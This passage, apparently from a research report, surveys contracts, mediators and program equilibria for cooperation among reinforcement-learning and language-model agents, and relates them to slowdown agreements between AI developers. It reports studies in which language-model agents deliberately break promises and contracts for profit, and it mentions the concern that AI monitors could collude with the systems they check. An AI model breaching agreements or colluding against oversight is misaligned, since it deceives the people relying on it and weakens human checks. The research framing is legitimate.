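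These theorems prove that a good equilibrium exists, but learning agents might not find it. The players still have to agree on how to divide the gain, for which Geffner and colleagues suggest a default such as equal shares. The procedure can also be slow, because the number of rounds in their construction grows in proportion to 1/δ.

### Paying only those who comply

Row committed itself in Chicken and in the public-good game by making promises that depended partly on its own action. The version of *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* without a mediator rules this out, because each payment depends only on the recipient's compliance. A self-enforcing transfer equilibrium is a set of strategies and payments in which each player receives payments at least as large as its gain from deviating, and pays any group of others no more than the worst loss it would suffer if they deviated. Despite the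 name, something still has to hold the payments and release them, such as a third party that keeps the money in escrow until the recipient has complied.

In the paper's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 0.6 and mutual defection gives each 0.2. A player that defects alone gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. Each promises to pay the other 0.4 for cooperating. That payment just covers the gain from defecting (1 − 0.6) and is less than the 0.6 the payer would lose if the other defected. When both cooperate, the payments cancel and each ends up with 0.6.

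The following game meets both conditions, yet a player can still gain by changing its payments and its action together.

| | Column helps | Column does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Row takes the risk** | 3, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **Row plays safe** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when Row takes the risk and Column helps. Column needs at least 2 to help, so Row keeps at most 1. If Row withdraws the payment but still takes the risk, Column does not help and Row gets 0. If Row still pays 2 but plays safe, it also gets 0. Neither change alone benefits Row, so the two conditions hold. But if Row makes both changes, it gets 2. Column could try to prevent this by paying Row at least 1 to take the risk, but Column would do better to withdraw that payment and help anyway, since it would still collect 2 from Row.

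The paper's mediator prevents this by announcing a strategy and a net payment for every player, which each player must accept or decline as a whole. In this game, the mediator could propose that Row take the risk and pay Column 0.5, and that Column help. Row would then get 2.5 and Column 0.5, compared with 2 and 0 if Row plays safe. A payment of 0.5 is enough because Column can't refuse to help once it has accepted.

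The paper's result for all finite games requires the offer to give each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself by staying out, even if the others tried to minimize its payoff. The paper assumes the mediator can rely on legal enforcement.

### Commitments that depend on the other side's commitment

A mediator can sometimes produce cooperation without any payments. In the prisoner's dilemma, players could delegate their decision to a mediator with a published rule. If both delegate, it cooperates for both, and if only one does, it defects for that player. When the other player has delegated, delegating yields −1, while acting alone yields −2 at best. When the other has not, delegating yields the same as defecting. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and a player who delegates doesn't risk cooperating alone. This is an action-binding contract that takes effect only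 if both sides enter it. Researchers have also trained mediators of this kind alongside learning agents.

Program equilibrium achieves something similar without a third party. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004, and Adam Kalai and colleagues developed it in 2010. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) defines it for a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

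Tennenholtz's program, CliqueBot, cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Two copies of it get −1 each in the prisoner's dilemma. A player that submits any other program against it faces defection and gets at most −2. But CliqueBot also defects against a program that behaves identically and differs only in the spacing of its code. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a player facing a program that always defects can do no better than defect.

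A more robust program, DupocBot, searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise, so a defector can never exploit it. Two DupocBots cooperate with each other when the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first find a proof about the other. The reason comes from Löb's theorem in mathematical logic, by which a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. The two programs' code makes "both cooperate" a statement of this kind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the general result as a proof of concept for cooperation between programs that are more transparent to one another than humans can be.

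Cooperation of this kind has been fragile in practice. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 prisoner's dilemma tournament in which entrants' programs received each other's source code. Analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament instead provided a safe way to simulate opponents.

Duclaux and colleagues point out that model weights, company bylaws and national constitutions can serve as commitments in the same way as software, provided that the other side can inspect them. In experiments where programs had only partial information about their opponents, greater transparency allowed more cooperation to be sustained in equilibrium. The researchers worry that AI systems that are supposed to check one another could cooperate by colluding, so they see limits on transparency as a possible safeguard.

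### What rival AI developers could use

An AI developer can commit itself to racing as well as to slowing down. If it signs customer contracts with heavy penalties for late delivery, slowing down becomes as costly for it as swerving was for Row. The penalty in a later safety agreement would then have to outweigh those it already faces, and its rivals might have to pay the difference. A developer could also sign the safety agreement first and then weaken it with other contracts. Jackson and Wilkie suggest clauses that exclude further contracts between the same parties. For developers, such clauses would also have to cover deals with investors and customers, or at least require the signatories to disclose them.

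Small steps would limit what a developer loses if a rival backs out. For example, developers could first admit outside evaluators, then disclose their largest training runs, and only then accept limits on them, each taking a step only after the others had completed the previous one. Geffner and colleagues compare their procedure to disarmament talks, in which states reduce their arsenals gradually so that none is exposed to attack. The method could fail for AI because rounds take time, and the theorem assumes that the underlying game stays the same between them. A developer that gains a decisive lead while the others are still negotiating may no longer fear a return to the race. Some steps, such as revealing a valuable training method, are also hard to divide or undo.

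A developer that fears slowing down alone could sign an agreement that takes effect only once named rivals have also signed. Anthropic made a similarly conditional statement in June, saying it would expect to slow down if others verifiably did, but nothing would carry this out automatically. Under such an agreement, every developer whose signature is required gains a veto and can demand concessions in return for signing. If the agreement can take effect without some developers, they can move ahead while the signatories slow down. The mediated mechanism addresses this by having the other players punish anyone who declines as severely as they can, but companies have few ways to do this to a competitor. Raising the penalty for a breach would not discourage developers from staying out, since it applies only to those that have signed.

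## Training reinforcement-learning agents to propose and accept contracts

An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts by acting more or less at random. It has to discover by trial and error which contracts to propose, which to accept and how to behave once a contract is in force, so it may miss a good equilibrium even where a theorem guarantees that one exists. Between 2020 and 2023, several groups of researchers tested whether agents could learn to use contracts, using small neural networks in simple games. The agents learned to make agreements, but often only after the researchers changed the training so that agents experienced agreements before they could choose them.

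### Bargaining over one number

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* covers five games. Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods consist of a single move, while in the other three the agents act over many steps in a changing environment. The designers wrote the contract for each game in advance, except for one number, which the agents negotiate.

| Game | The dilemma | What the number sets |
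|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each agent gains by defecting | What a defector pays the others |
| Public Goods | Contributions to a shared pot benefit everyone but cost the contributor | What an agent pays for holding back its contribution |
| Harvest | Apples grow back slowly where few remain, but each agent gains by eating them now | What an agent pays for eating an apple where few are left |
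| Cleanup | Apples need a clean river, but cleaning earns nothing | What the others pay an agent for each square it cleans |
| Emergency Merge | An emergency vehicle needs to pass other cars where lanes merge, but each car loses time by giving way | What the emergency vehicle pays the cars that let it go ahead |

Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts with three other ways of training groups of two, four and eight agents. In joint training, one learner controls all the agents and maximises their total reward. This gives a rough idea of what full cooperation could achieve, although the learner can miss the best plan because the number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the group. In separate training, each agent maximises its own reward and has no means of commitment. In gifting, agents can give reward to one another during play.

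In the simplest form of contracting, the agents train separately, with a round of negotiation added. They learn to negotiate and to play at the same time.

### Why learners refuse good contracts

Learning whether to sign a contract while also learning how to play under it is hard even in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players that choose at random each get −1.5 on average without a contract (the mean of −1, −3, 0 and −2) and the same under the 1.5 contract (the mean of −1, −1.5, −1.5 and −2), so at first they gain nothing by signing. The contract becomes valuable once they have learned to cooperate under it, but they can only learn that in games where they have signed.

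Contracts rarely take effect in large groups early in training, because every agent except the proposer has to accept. If each agent independently accepts half the time, a contract takes effect in one game out of 2 with two agents, one out of 8 with four, and one out of 128 with eight.

In Cleanup, the agents also need a lot of practice before a contract benefits them. One agent has to reach the river and clean it, and the others have to wait for the apples to grow and then eat them. Until they can all do this, the agents that give up reward to have the river cleaned may get nothing in return and learn to refuse the contract. Plain contracting fails in the larger Cleanup games.

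Christoffersen and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which divides the training into two phases:

1. The training program draws contracts at random and imposes them on the agents. The agents can see the terms, and they learn how to play under many different contracts.
2. The designers freeze the way the agents play. The agents now learn only which contracts to propose and accept.

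The method borrows from multi-objective reinforcement learning, in which one agent learns to pursue many goals and takes the current goal as an input. Each contract changes the agents' rewards, so in effect it gives them a new goal.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the first phase would teach players to cooperate when the transfer is above 1 and to defect when it is below 1. In the second phase, a transfer of 0.5 would give each player a payoff of −2 and a transfer of 1.5 would give each −1, so the players could immediately tell that the contract with the larger transfer is better.

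Agents cannot refuse contracts during the first phase of MOCA. This does no harm in a simulation, where an agent can play thousands of games under bad terms and start again. AI developers would have to judge a proposed slowdown without having experienced one, so they might reject terms that would have benefited them.

### How well the contracts worked

In most settings (the Prisoner's Dilemma, Cleanup, Emergency Merge and the larger Harvest games), agents trained with MOCA reached a higher total reward than agents that trained separately or could give gifts. The results were less clear in two-agent Harvest and Public Goods. Gifts helped little because nothing obliged recipients to return them.

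Christoffersen and colleagues ran each setting only five times, so one failed run can lower a method's average by a fifth of the difference between success and failure. Small differences between the methods are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another. The failure of plain contracting in large Cleanup games is more convincing because there is also a clear reason to expect it.

Haupt and colleagues keep MOCA in the 2024 journal version and describe the choice between richer contracts and an easier search as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration. A contract with only one number to set makes the search about as easy as it can be, so the good results are weak evidence of how well agents would do if they had to write the terms themselves.

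### Alliances between two players against a third

Hughes, Anthony and colleagues (2020) used action-binding contracts in an earlier experiment, *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, which studied agreements between two players who compete with a third. They generated 1,000 simple three-player games at random. In 54% of them, one player could put the other two in a social dilemma by sticking to a fixed strategy.

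Their main game, Gifting, is unrelated to the gifts of reward described above. Each of three players starts with five chips of its own colour. On its turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or throw it away. When all the players have run out of their own chips, whoever holds the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first place share it.

Giving away a chip helps a rival, so each player does best to throw its chips away. If all three do this, they tie and get a third each. Two players who exchanged chips would get half each and leave the other player with nothing, but each would have an incentive to take its partner's chip and give nothing back.

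Agents that trained separately quickly learned to throw away all their chips and did not become reliable partners for one another. When the researchers replaced one of them with a program that copied another player's moves, that player learned to take advantage of this reliable partner. It gave chips to the program, and the two shared the prize.

Hughes and colleagues next let the players offer contracts at every step. Each offer names a partner and an action for each of the two players. If two players make matching offers, the software lets them take only the actions they promised. When two of the three players could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and shut out the third. When all three could, they competed to sign, and across 50 test games the players that signed more contracts to exchange chips tended to collect more chips.

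The prize is always 1, so whatever the two partners gained from these contracts, the third player lost. An agreement between two AI developers could likewise benefit both while harming a rival or the public.

In a second version, players could break contracts they had signed. They had six steps to keep their promise and received a penalty of 1 if they failed. This made learning harder, because a player can avoid the penalty either by keeping its contracts or by never signing any. Agents that are still acting at random break most of their promises, so they learn to stop signing before they become good enough to keep them.

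The researchers solved this by sometimes making agents sign randomly chosen contracts during training, much as MOCA later imposed contracts in its first phase. The agents first learned to sign contracts to throw chips away, which they were doing anyway, and later discovered contracts to exchange chips. They gave each other fewer chips than when the software controlled their actions. Hughes and colleagues suggest this was probably because players sometimes broke their contracts. Yet the penalty was as large as the whole prize, so players could hardly ever gain by doing so. A penalty large enough to deter violations in theory may still not produce full compliance among agents that learn imperfectly.

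### Mediators that agents choose to trust

A mediator, which acts for the agents that delegate to it, also has to attract agents that are still learning. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) compares two mediators in a two-agent version of Cleanup. At the first step, each agent decides whether to delegate all its later moves. If both delegate, either mediator makes them cooperate.

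When only one agent delegates, the Punishing Mediator uses that agent to reduce the other's reward as much as possible. The Pareto Mediator instead lets both agents play as they would have without a mediator, so delegating carries no risk.

The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto Mediator every time, and they earned much more than in the original game. They never learned to delegate to the Punishing Mediator. Early in training, when one agent delegated, the other usually did not, and both then got low rewards. The threat of punishment should in theory give everyone a reason to join, but the agents had to go through the punishment many times before they could discover the benefits of joining together, and they stopped delegating before then. A safety agreement could fail in the same way if its first few signatories had to punish everyone else and were harmed themselves by doing so.

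Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained the mediator at the same time as the agents, so it had to learn how to act for them. Their first version, the naive mediator, maximises the total reward of the agents that delegate to it. This was enough to produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where both agents delegated about 96% of the time and the mediator learned to cooperate only when both had delegated.

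The naive mediator was not enough in a public-good game with three agents. Each agent can contribute 1, and the game doubles the total and divides it equally among all three. If everyone contributes, each gains 1. If only two contribute, they each gain 1/3 and the other agent gains 4/3. The naive mediator contributes for any two agents that delegate, so the third does better by staying out.

The solution is to make the mediator contribute less often when some agents haven't delegated. If it contributes only 75% of the time when two agents have delegated, the outsider can expect three quarters of four thirds, or 1, which is no more than it would get by joining.

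Ivanov and colleagues did not program in the 75%. Instead, they trained a second version, the constrained mediator, to meet two conditions. An agent that delegates should do at least as well as it would by staying out, and an agent that stays out should do no better than it would by delegating. When the mediator chooses an action for one of its members, it maximises

total reward of all members + λ × that member's reward − μ × outsiders' rewards

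where each outsider has its own μ. The training process raises λ when members would do better outside, and raises μ when outsiders do better than they would as members. With three agents, the mediator learned to contribute 77% of the time for a group of two, close to the calculated 75%.

| Agents in the public-good game | Reward with the naive mediator | Reward with the constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|
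| 3 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

Rewards are on a scale from 0 to 1. The naive mediator was nearly useless in the larger groups, where agents rarely delegated to it and it rarely contributed on behalf of those that did.

Without payments between agents, a mediator can't always achieve as high a total reward as a formal contract. In another of the games, two agents get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate, but the second agent can also sacrifice its whole reward so that the first gets 5. The naive mediator always tried to make the second agent sacrifice its reward, so the second agent refused to delegate. To keep the second agent willing, a mediator can do no better than choosing cooperation and sacrifice equally often, for an average total of 4.5. The constrained mediator reached about 4.35. With a formal contract, the first agent could pay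 the second a little over 1 for each sacrifice, and the total would be 5.

Longer commitments also increased rewards. In a public-good game of ten rounds with three agents, the constrained mediator achieved a reward of 0.478 when agents could leave after each round, and 0.986 when they had to commit for all ten. The naive mediator's reward rose from 0.145 to 0.963. A two-round game shows one reason. Cooperation lowers the first agent's reward by 1 in the first round and raises it by 2 in the second, so the agent refuses in the first round if it can decide each round separately, but accepts if it must accept or reject both together. An agreement between AI developers could similarly combine a step that hurts one developer with a later step that makes up for the loss, provided that the developer could not drop out in between.

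### What the designers supplied

In the five games with formal contracts, people helped the agents considerably by choosing the form of the contract, so the agents only had to choose a number. Ivanov and colleagues point this out, and in 2023 they wrote that developing an algorithm that could learn both the conditions for payment and the amounts was an open problem.

Later research has tried to find better contract terms. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies a principal, a party that pays another (the agent) to act on its behalf. The principal first learns its contracts while it can see the agent's estimates of what each action is worth. The researchers then test those contracts on new agents, trained from scratch, whose estimates the principal cannot see. This is harder than bargaining with familiar partners, and closer to a company's position when it makes an offer to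 a rival.

*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) automates the search for contracts that are both feasible and effective, including in Cleanup, where a principal recruits agents to clean. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) trains a principal to take fairness into account. The principal learns to offer every agent the same simple contract, which evens out their rewards without lowering overall performance. Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, by contrast, allows the proposer to keep the whole gain.

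People also decided what the contracts should measure. In Harvest, the designers knew that eating the last apples in an area does the damage, so they could write a rule to detect it. AI developers have no agreed measure of dangerous progress. They could limit the computing power used in training, but a developer might still make a dangerous advance with a better algorithm. If a contract penalizes the wrong thing, agents cannot fix it by bargaining over the size of the penalty.

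Finally, the designers built in perfect enforcement. Even when Hughes and colleagues let players break their promises, the software detected every breach and deducted the penalty. They left it to future research whether a system of contracts could arise among learning agents without outside enforcement.

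## Contracts negotiated by language-model agents

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and propose a contract without first playing the thousands of games under imposed terms that the reinforcement-learning agents needed. In 2026 several research groups tested how well agents built on such models negotiate and keep agreements. Contracts usually helped when software enforced precise terms, but agents that were free to break a contract often did so.

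### Contracts compared with three alternatives

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four social dilemmas. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one of which reasoned step by step before answering. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points.

The games included the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public-good game. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both players get that many points. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number gets that number plus 2, and the other gets the lower number minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other slightly. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns.

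The table shows the average scores, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer records | Partners change every round, and players see their new partners' recent games and those of earlier partners | 0.23 | – |
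| Reputation, shorter records | The same, without the earlier partners' games | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round, and see the last three rounds | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | Players can hand their move to a mediator with a published rule | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players can sign a contract that moves points between them | 0.80 | 1.00 |

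Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support full cooperation in some equilibrium, so the differences in results reflect how well the models used them. Reputation worked badly partly because several models free-rode before any model had a record. Models were also less likely to cooperate with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history.

The ranking was different in a stag hunt, which the researchers ran as a check. Full cooperation in that game pays 5, and the average payoff was 3.7 with no mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediation and about 4.9 with either kind of reputation. Contracts did not help GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B settle on the better equilibrium, possibly because the extra payments made a simple game harder to reason about. If AI developers are in a stag hunt, the high score for contracts in the four dilemmas is little evidence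 of how well contracts would work for them.

### Proposing, voting and signing

The models wrote the contracts themselves. Each player proposed a contract that assigned a whole number to every action. An agent taking that action would receive that amount from the others, or pay it to them if the number was negative. The players then voted for as many proposals as they liked, and the proposal with the most votes won, with ties broken at random. The winning contract took effect only if every player then chose to sign it.

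In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposals made cooperation weakly dominant, meaning never worse than defecting and sometimes better. Defecting gains a player 1, so the awards for the two actions had to differ by more than 1, and in Qwen3-30B's proposals they differed by exactly 1. In the public-good game, 94% of proposals made cooperation weakly dominant. The trust game was harder. Its second player gets 20 by keeping the returns of an investment and 10 by sharing them, so the awards have to differ by at least 10. Claude's proposals succeeded 83% of the time, and those of the other models between 50% and 67%.

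One good proposal was often enough, because the other agents could vote for it. In most games, at least one contract was approved by every player 70% to 90% of the time, and all the players signed the winning contract even more often. Everyone refusing to sign was still an equilibrium in theory, but these agents lost nothing by signing.

A signed contract can still leave a party worse off. In the public-good game, Claude averaged 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Its results varied widely between runs, but Tewolde and colleagues also say it was sometimes "overly nice" to models that defected.

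### When higher-scoring models spread

The last column of the table comes from a calculation that imitates users switching to whichever model scores best. It starts with equal numbers of all six models and, over 1,000 steps, increases the share of models that do well against the current population. Without a mechanism, this drives out the more cooperative models and lowers every model's score. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it produces almost full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues could not do the calculation for the reputation mechanism.

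Scores rose because models that played badly, especially GPT-4o, became rare, not because any model learned during this process. That is encouraging for a market where users can choose their agents, but less so for a treaty or an industry agreement, since nobody can replace a state or a rival company that negotiates badly.

Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so the averages over many combinations are much more reliable than any single result. The games are also tiny, and each contract needs only two to four numbers.

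### Trading passage across a board

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) studied agreements that have to last for many moves. In their game, CT-Bench, two agents cross a four-by-four board from one corner to the opposite one. Moving onto a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. One agent starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips for the green corner squares. An agent that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and an agent that does not scores nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, so the two agents can score at most 140 points together, which counts as a joint reward of 1.

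Both agents can cross alone on 20 of the 80 boards, only the red agent can on 40, and neither can on the remaining 20, which are mutually dependent.

The agents can promise to pay for some of each other's later steps, and can refuse when the time comes. Without a contract they broke 32% of these promises on average, although the rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. A contract, which they had up to eight turns to negotiate before play, made some of the payments binding. Wyse and colleagues compared two ways of recording it:

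- **Coded contract:** A separate model, the judge, turns the conversation into a list of squares and who pays for each. Both agents confirm the list, and the software then makes the payments. An agent that has run out of the chips it owes scores 0.
- **Natural-language contract:** The conversation itself is the contract. Whenever an agent wants to move, the judge rereads the conversation and decides whether the other agent agreed to pay.

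| | Joint reward on all boards | Both agents finish on mutually dependent boards |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0.77 | 61% |
| Natural-language contract | 0.75 | 46% |
| Coded contract | 0.89 | 79% |

### Why the natural-language contracts did worse

The judge does not seem to be the cause. It made only 3 mistakes in the 1,155 moves it approved, each time confusing a square with a nearby one. That count leaves out any moves it wrongly rejected, but the two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, roughly 2.6 a game.

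On the mutually dependent boards, each agent needed two chips from the other, so a typical contract left the pair slightly short and they had to make further deals during play. They proposed 3.0 such deals per game with coded contracts but only 1.4 with natural-language contracts. Agents that declined to trade cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time when it was in natural language and 74% when it was coded. Agents with natural-language contracts apparently thought the conversation had settled more than it had.

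However, agents with a coded contract had software apply the terms and also saw and confirmed an exact list of them. Such a list might have helped just as much if a judge had applied it. The judge's task was also easy, since it only had to match squares to a conversation. Deciding whether a developer had done "adequate" safety testing would leave far more room for error and dispute.

Coded contracts helped mainly because they replaced promises that agents could break. In a second version of the game, where agents swapped chips immediately, coded contracts raised the joint reward only from 0.81 to 0.84.

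### Who gained on unequal boards

On the boards that only the red agent could cross alone, coded contracts raised the other agent's average reward by 68%, while the red agent's did not change significantly. This is nearly the opposite of Christoffersen and colleagues' theorem, in which the proposer keeps the whole gain. Although the red agent spoke first and had the better fallback, 49% of the coded contracts on these boards had each agent pay for the same number of squares.

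The split was much more uneven when agents negotiated over points instead of squares. These contracts set how many points an agent would hand over if it reached the goal, and on 39% of the unequal boards only one side would receive any. An agent can demand more points when it knows how badly its partner needs a deal. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, the stronger agent secured a net 12.9 points when the two could see each other's positions and chips, and 5.1 when they could not.

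Wyse and colleagues ran most models only once on each board, but they ran GPT-4.1 five times, and the ranking of the contracts stayed the same. All six models are from 2025. In the main experiments, each model played only against a copy of itself, which removes much of the uncertainty about what a partner will do.

A smaller test paired different models on the mutually dependent boards. When Qwen-3-30B moved first against GPT-4.1 without a contract, it broke 96 of its 102 promises and averaged 51.5 points, while GPT-4.1 averaged 3.2. With coded contracts, Qwen could not break its promises and both models scored higher, with Qwen averaging 65.2 points and GPT-4.1 averaging 48.5.

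### When agents can break the contract

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation called ContractSim, in which a customer and a caterer negotiate in ordinary language over deliveries of pizza, pasta and soup. They then carry out the contract over 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. No court or software enforces the contract, so either side can stop paying or delivering. The models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, are newer than those in the other two studies.

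The models agreed on a contract in 159 of 162 negotiations, but about 15% of the contracts were not expected to benefit both sides. The models did worst when ingredient prices, spoilage and delivery losses were hard to predict. In one such setting, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. The models added clauses covering supply shortages only when the researchers prompted them to.

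To test whether the models would keep to a contract, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made ones and paired them with a program that complied as long as its partner did. The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate, when it played the customer. It typically withheld the last payment after all the food had arrived, and averaged 366 points, compared with 344 for a customer that complied. An agreement between AI developers would have the same weakness if one of them still had obligations to meet after the others had met theirs.

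Breaches remained common even when the contract was easy to fulfil. A preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches and 56% of the suppliers' as deliberate. The researchers had told the models simply to maximise their own payoff, so the results show how agents act for a user who asks only for profit. Telling the models not to be the first to break a contract, or that they would deal with the same partner again, cut the breach rate to between 3% and 13%. It also removed much of their extra profit, which gives users a reason to leave such instructions out.

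Language-model agents also often break promises that no contract enforces. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models departed from a publicly announced action in 56.6% of one-shot scenarios. The researchers had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen the promises they broke. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the same group had agents state a private plan before each announcement. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to do so. The same model could be always honest in one game and almost never honest in another. Some models treated announcements as binding while others did not, and this led to a gap in payoffs that lasted for all ten rounds.

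Preventing a breach may work better than punishing one. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade outperformed both costly sanctions and a court that checked complaints against a public ledger. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026), agents can leave a financial commitment only by giving one round's notice, and the software keeps their money locked in until then.

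*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) goes further and proposes commitments that agents cannot break. Even these depend on things outside the contract, such as a payment service that enforces its spending limits. The paper suggests that the parties list each such assumption before signing, along with the evidence for it, who is responsible for it and what happens if it fails. For example, if payment records did not match the instructions, the contract could trigger a refund from money set aside in advance.

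## Checking whether the terms were kept and setting the penalty

In the experiments with enforced contracts, the software that applied a contract could detect every breach. Christoffersen and colleagues' smaller contracts need less information but still assume that every deviation is detectable. An inspector of a real company may miss a breach or accuse a company that kept to the agreement. Both errors raise the penalty needed to deter a breach.

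### How detection errors raise the penalty

In the prisoner's dilemma introduced at the start, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. Suppose an inspector checks both players after they move, reporting a defector with probability *p* and wrongly reporting a cooperator with probability *q*. Each reported player must pay the other *t*.

A player that defects gains 1 and expects to pay *pt*. A player that cooperates still expects to pay *qt*, because of false alarms. What it receives from the other player depends only on the other's action, so it makes no difference to the choice. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if

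*pt* − *qt* ≥ 1, which means *t* ≥ 1/(*p* − *q*)

| Chance of catching a breach (*p*) | Chance of a false alarm (*q*) | Smallest sufficient transfer (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | None |

With perfect inspection the threshold is 1, as before. With *p* = 0.25 and *q* = 0.05 it rises to 1/0.2, or 5, so the contract with a penalty of 1.5 would no longer deter anyone. If the inspector reports cooperators as often as defectors, no penalty works, because cooperating doesn't make a player less likely to be accused.

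False alarms also lead to penalties for players that comply. With a transfer of 5, each cooperating player expects to pay 0.25. These payments cancel on average if they go to the other player, but this gives each player a reason to make false accusations. If the payments go to a government instead, each player ends up with −1.25 rather than −1, which is still better than the −2 from mutual defection. In general, each player loses *q*/(*p* − *q*) when a government receives the payments. Once *q* reaches half of *p*, that loss is 1, which cancels the gain from cooperating.

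### Offenders that cannot pay or that keep their lead

If a company has only 3 to lose, it will never pay more than 3, whether the contract sets the penalty at 5 or at 500. Defecting then raises its expected payment by only 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, and gains it 1, so it defects. A deposit would stop a company from refusing to pay a penalty it can afford, but this company could not deposit more than 3. Better inspection would help. If the chance of penalizing a company that defects (*p*) rose to 0.4, and the chance of penalizing one that complies (*q*) stayed at 0.05, a penalty of 2.9 would be enough.

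The problem is worse if a breach wins a lasting lead. If a single defection gained a player 1 in every round from then on, it would be worth 100 with a discount factor of 0.99, and deterring it with the same inspector would take a penalty of 500. If the penalty came 50 rounds late, discounting would reduce its value by about 40%, so the penalty would have to be about 830. An AI developer might also gain a lead so large that nobody could enforce a penalty against it. Deterrence would then depend on the chance of catching the breach before the lead is secure.

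A contract could try to take back the gain from a violation, for example by requiring the offender to delete a forbidden model. That would work less well if the offender had also discovered a better training method, because its researchers would still know the method.

### Limits on training compute

The parties also have to agree on what the inspector should measure. One candidate is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Large training runs need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely, and a developer can calculate whether a planned run would exceed the limit.

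In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave developers a reason to doubt this measure. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. If an agreement had banned larger training runs, Anthropic could still have trained most of its 2026 models. Kaplan adds that public estimates of their compute have typically been too high, so an inspector who relied on such estimates might have raised false alarms.

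A fixed compute limit also becomes weaker over time. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Different statistical assumptions can change some of these estimates almost tenfold. If the compute needed fell fivefold each year, then after two years a developer could use 10²⁶ operations to match a model that had once needed 25 times as many. To hold capabilities steady, the parties would have to cut the limit to a fifth of its previous level every year, but they would not know the true rate.

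They could instead cap all the compute a developer uses for research, including its experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 to examine how much such caps might hold back new methods. For the innovations that took significant resources to develop, compute requirements double each year, which should make caps more effective. Even so, the analysis suggests that caps alone are unlikely to slow innovation dramatically.

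### Limits on pretraining loss

An agreement could also limit how good the models become. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way to do this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. Its loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(*x*), where *x* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92, and one that always gave it 50% would have a lower, and therefore better, loss of 0.69.

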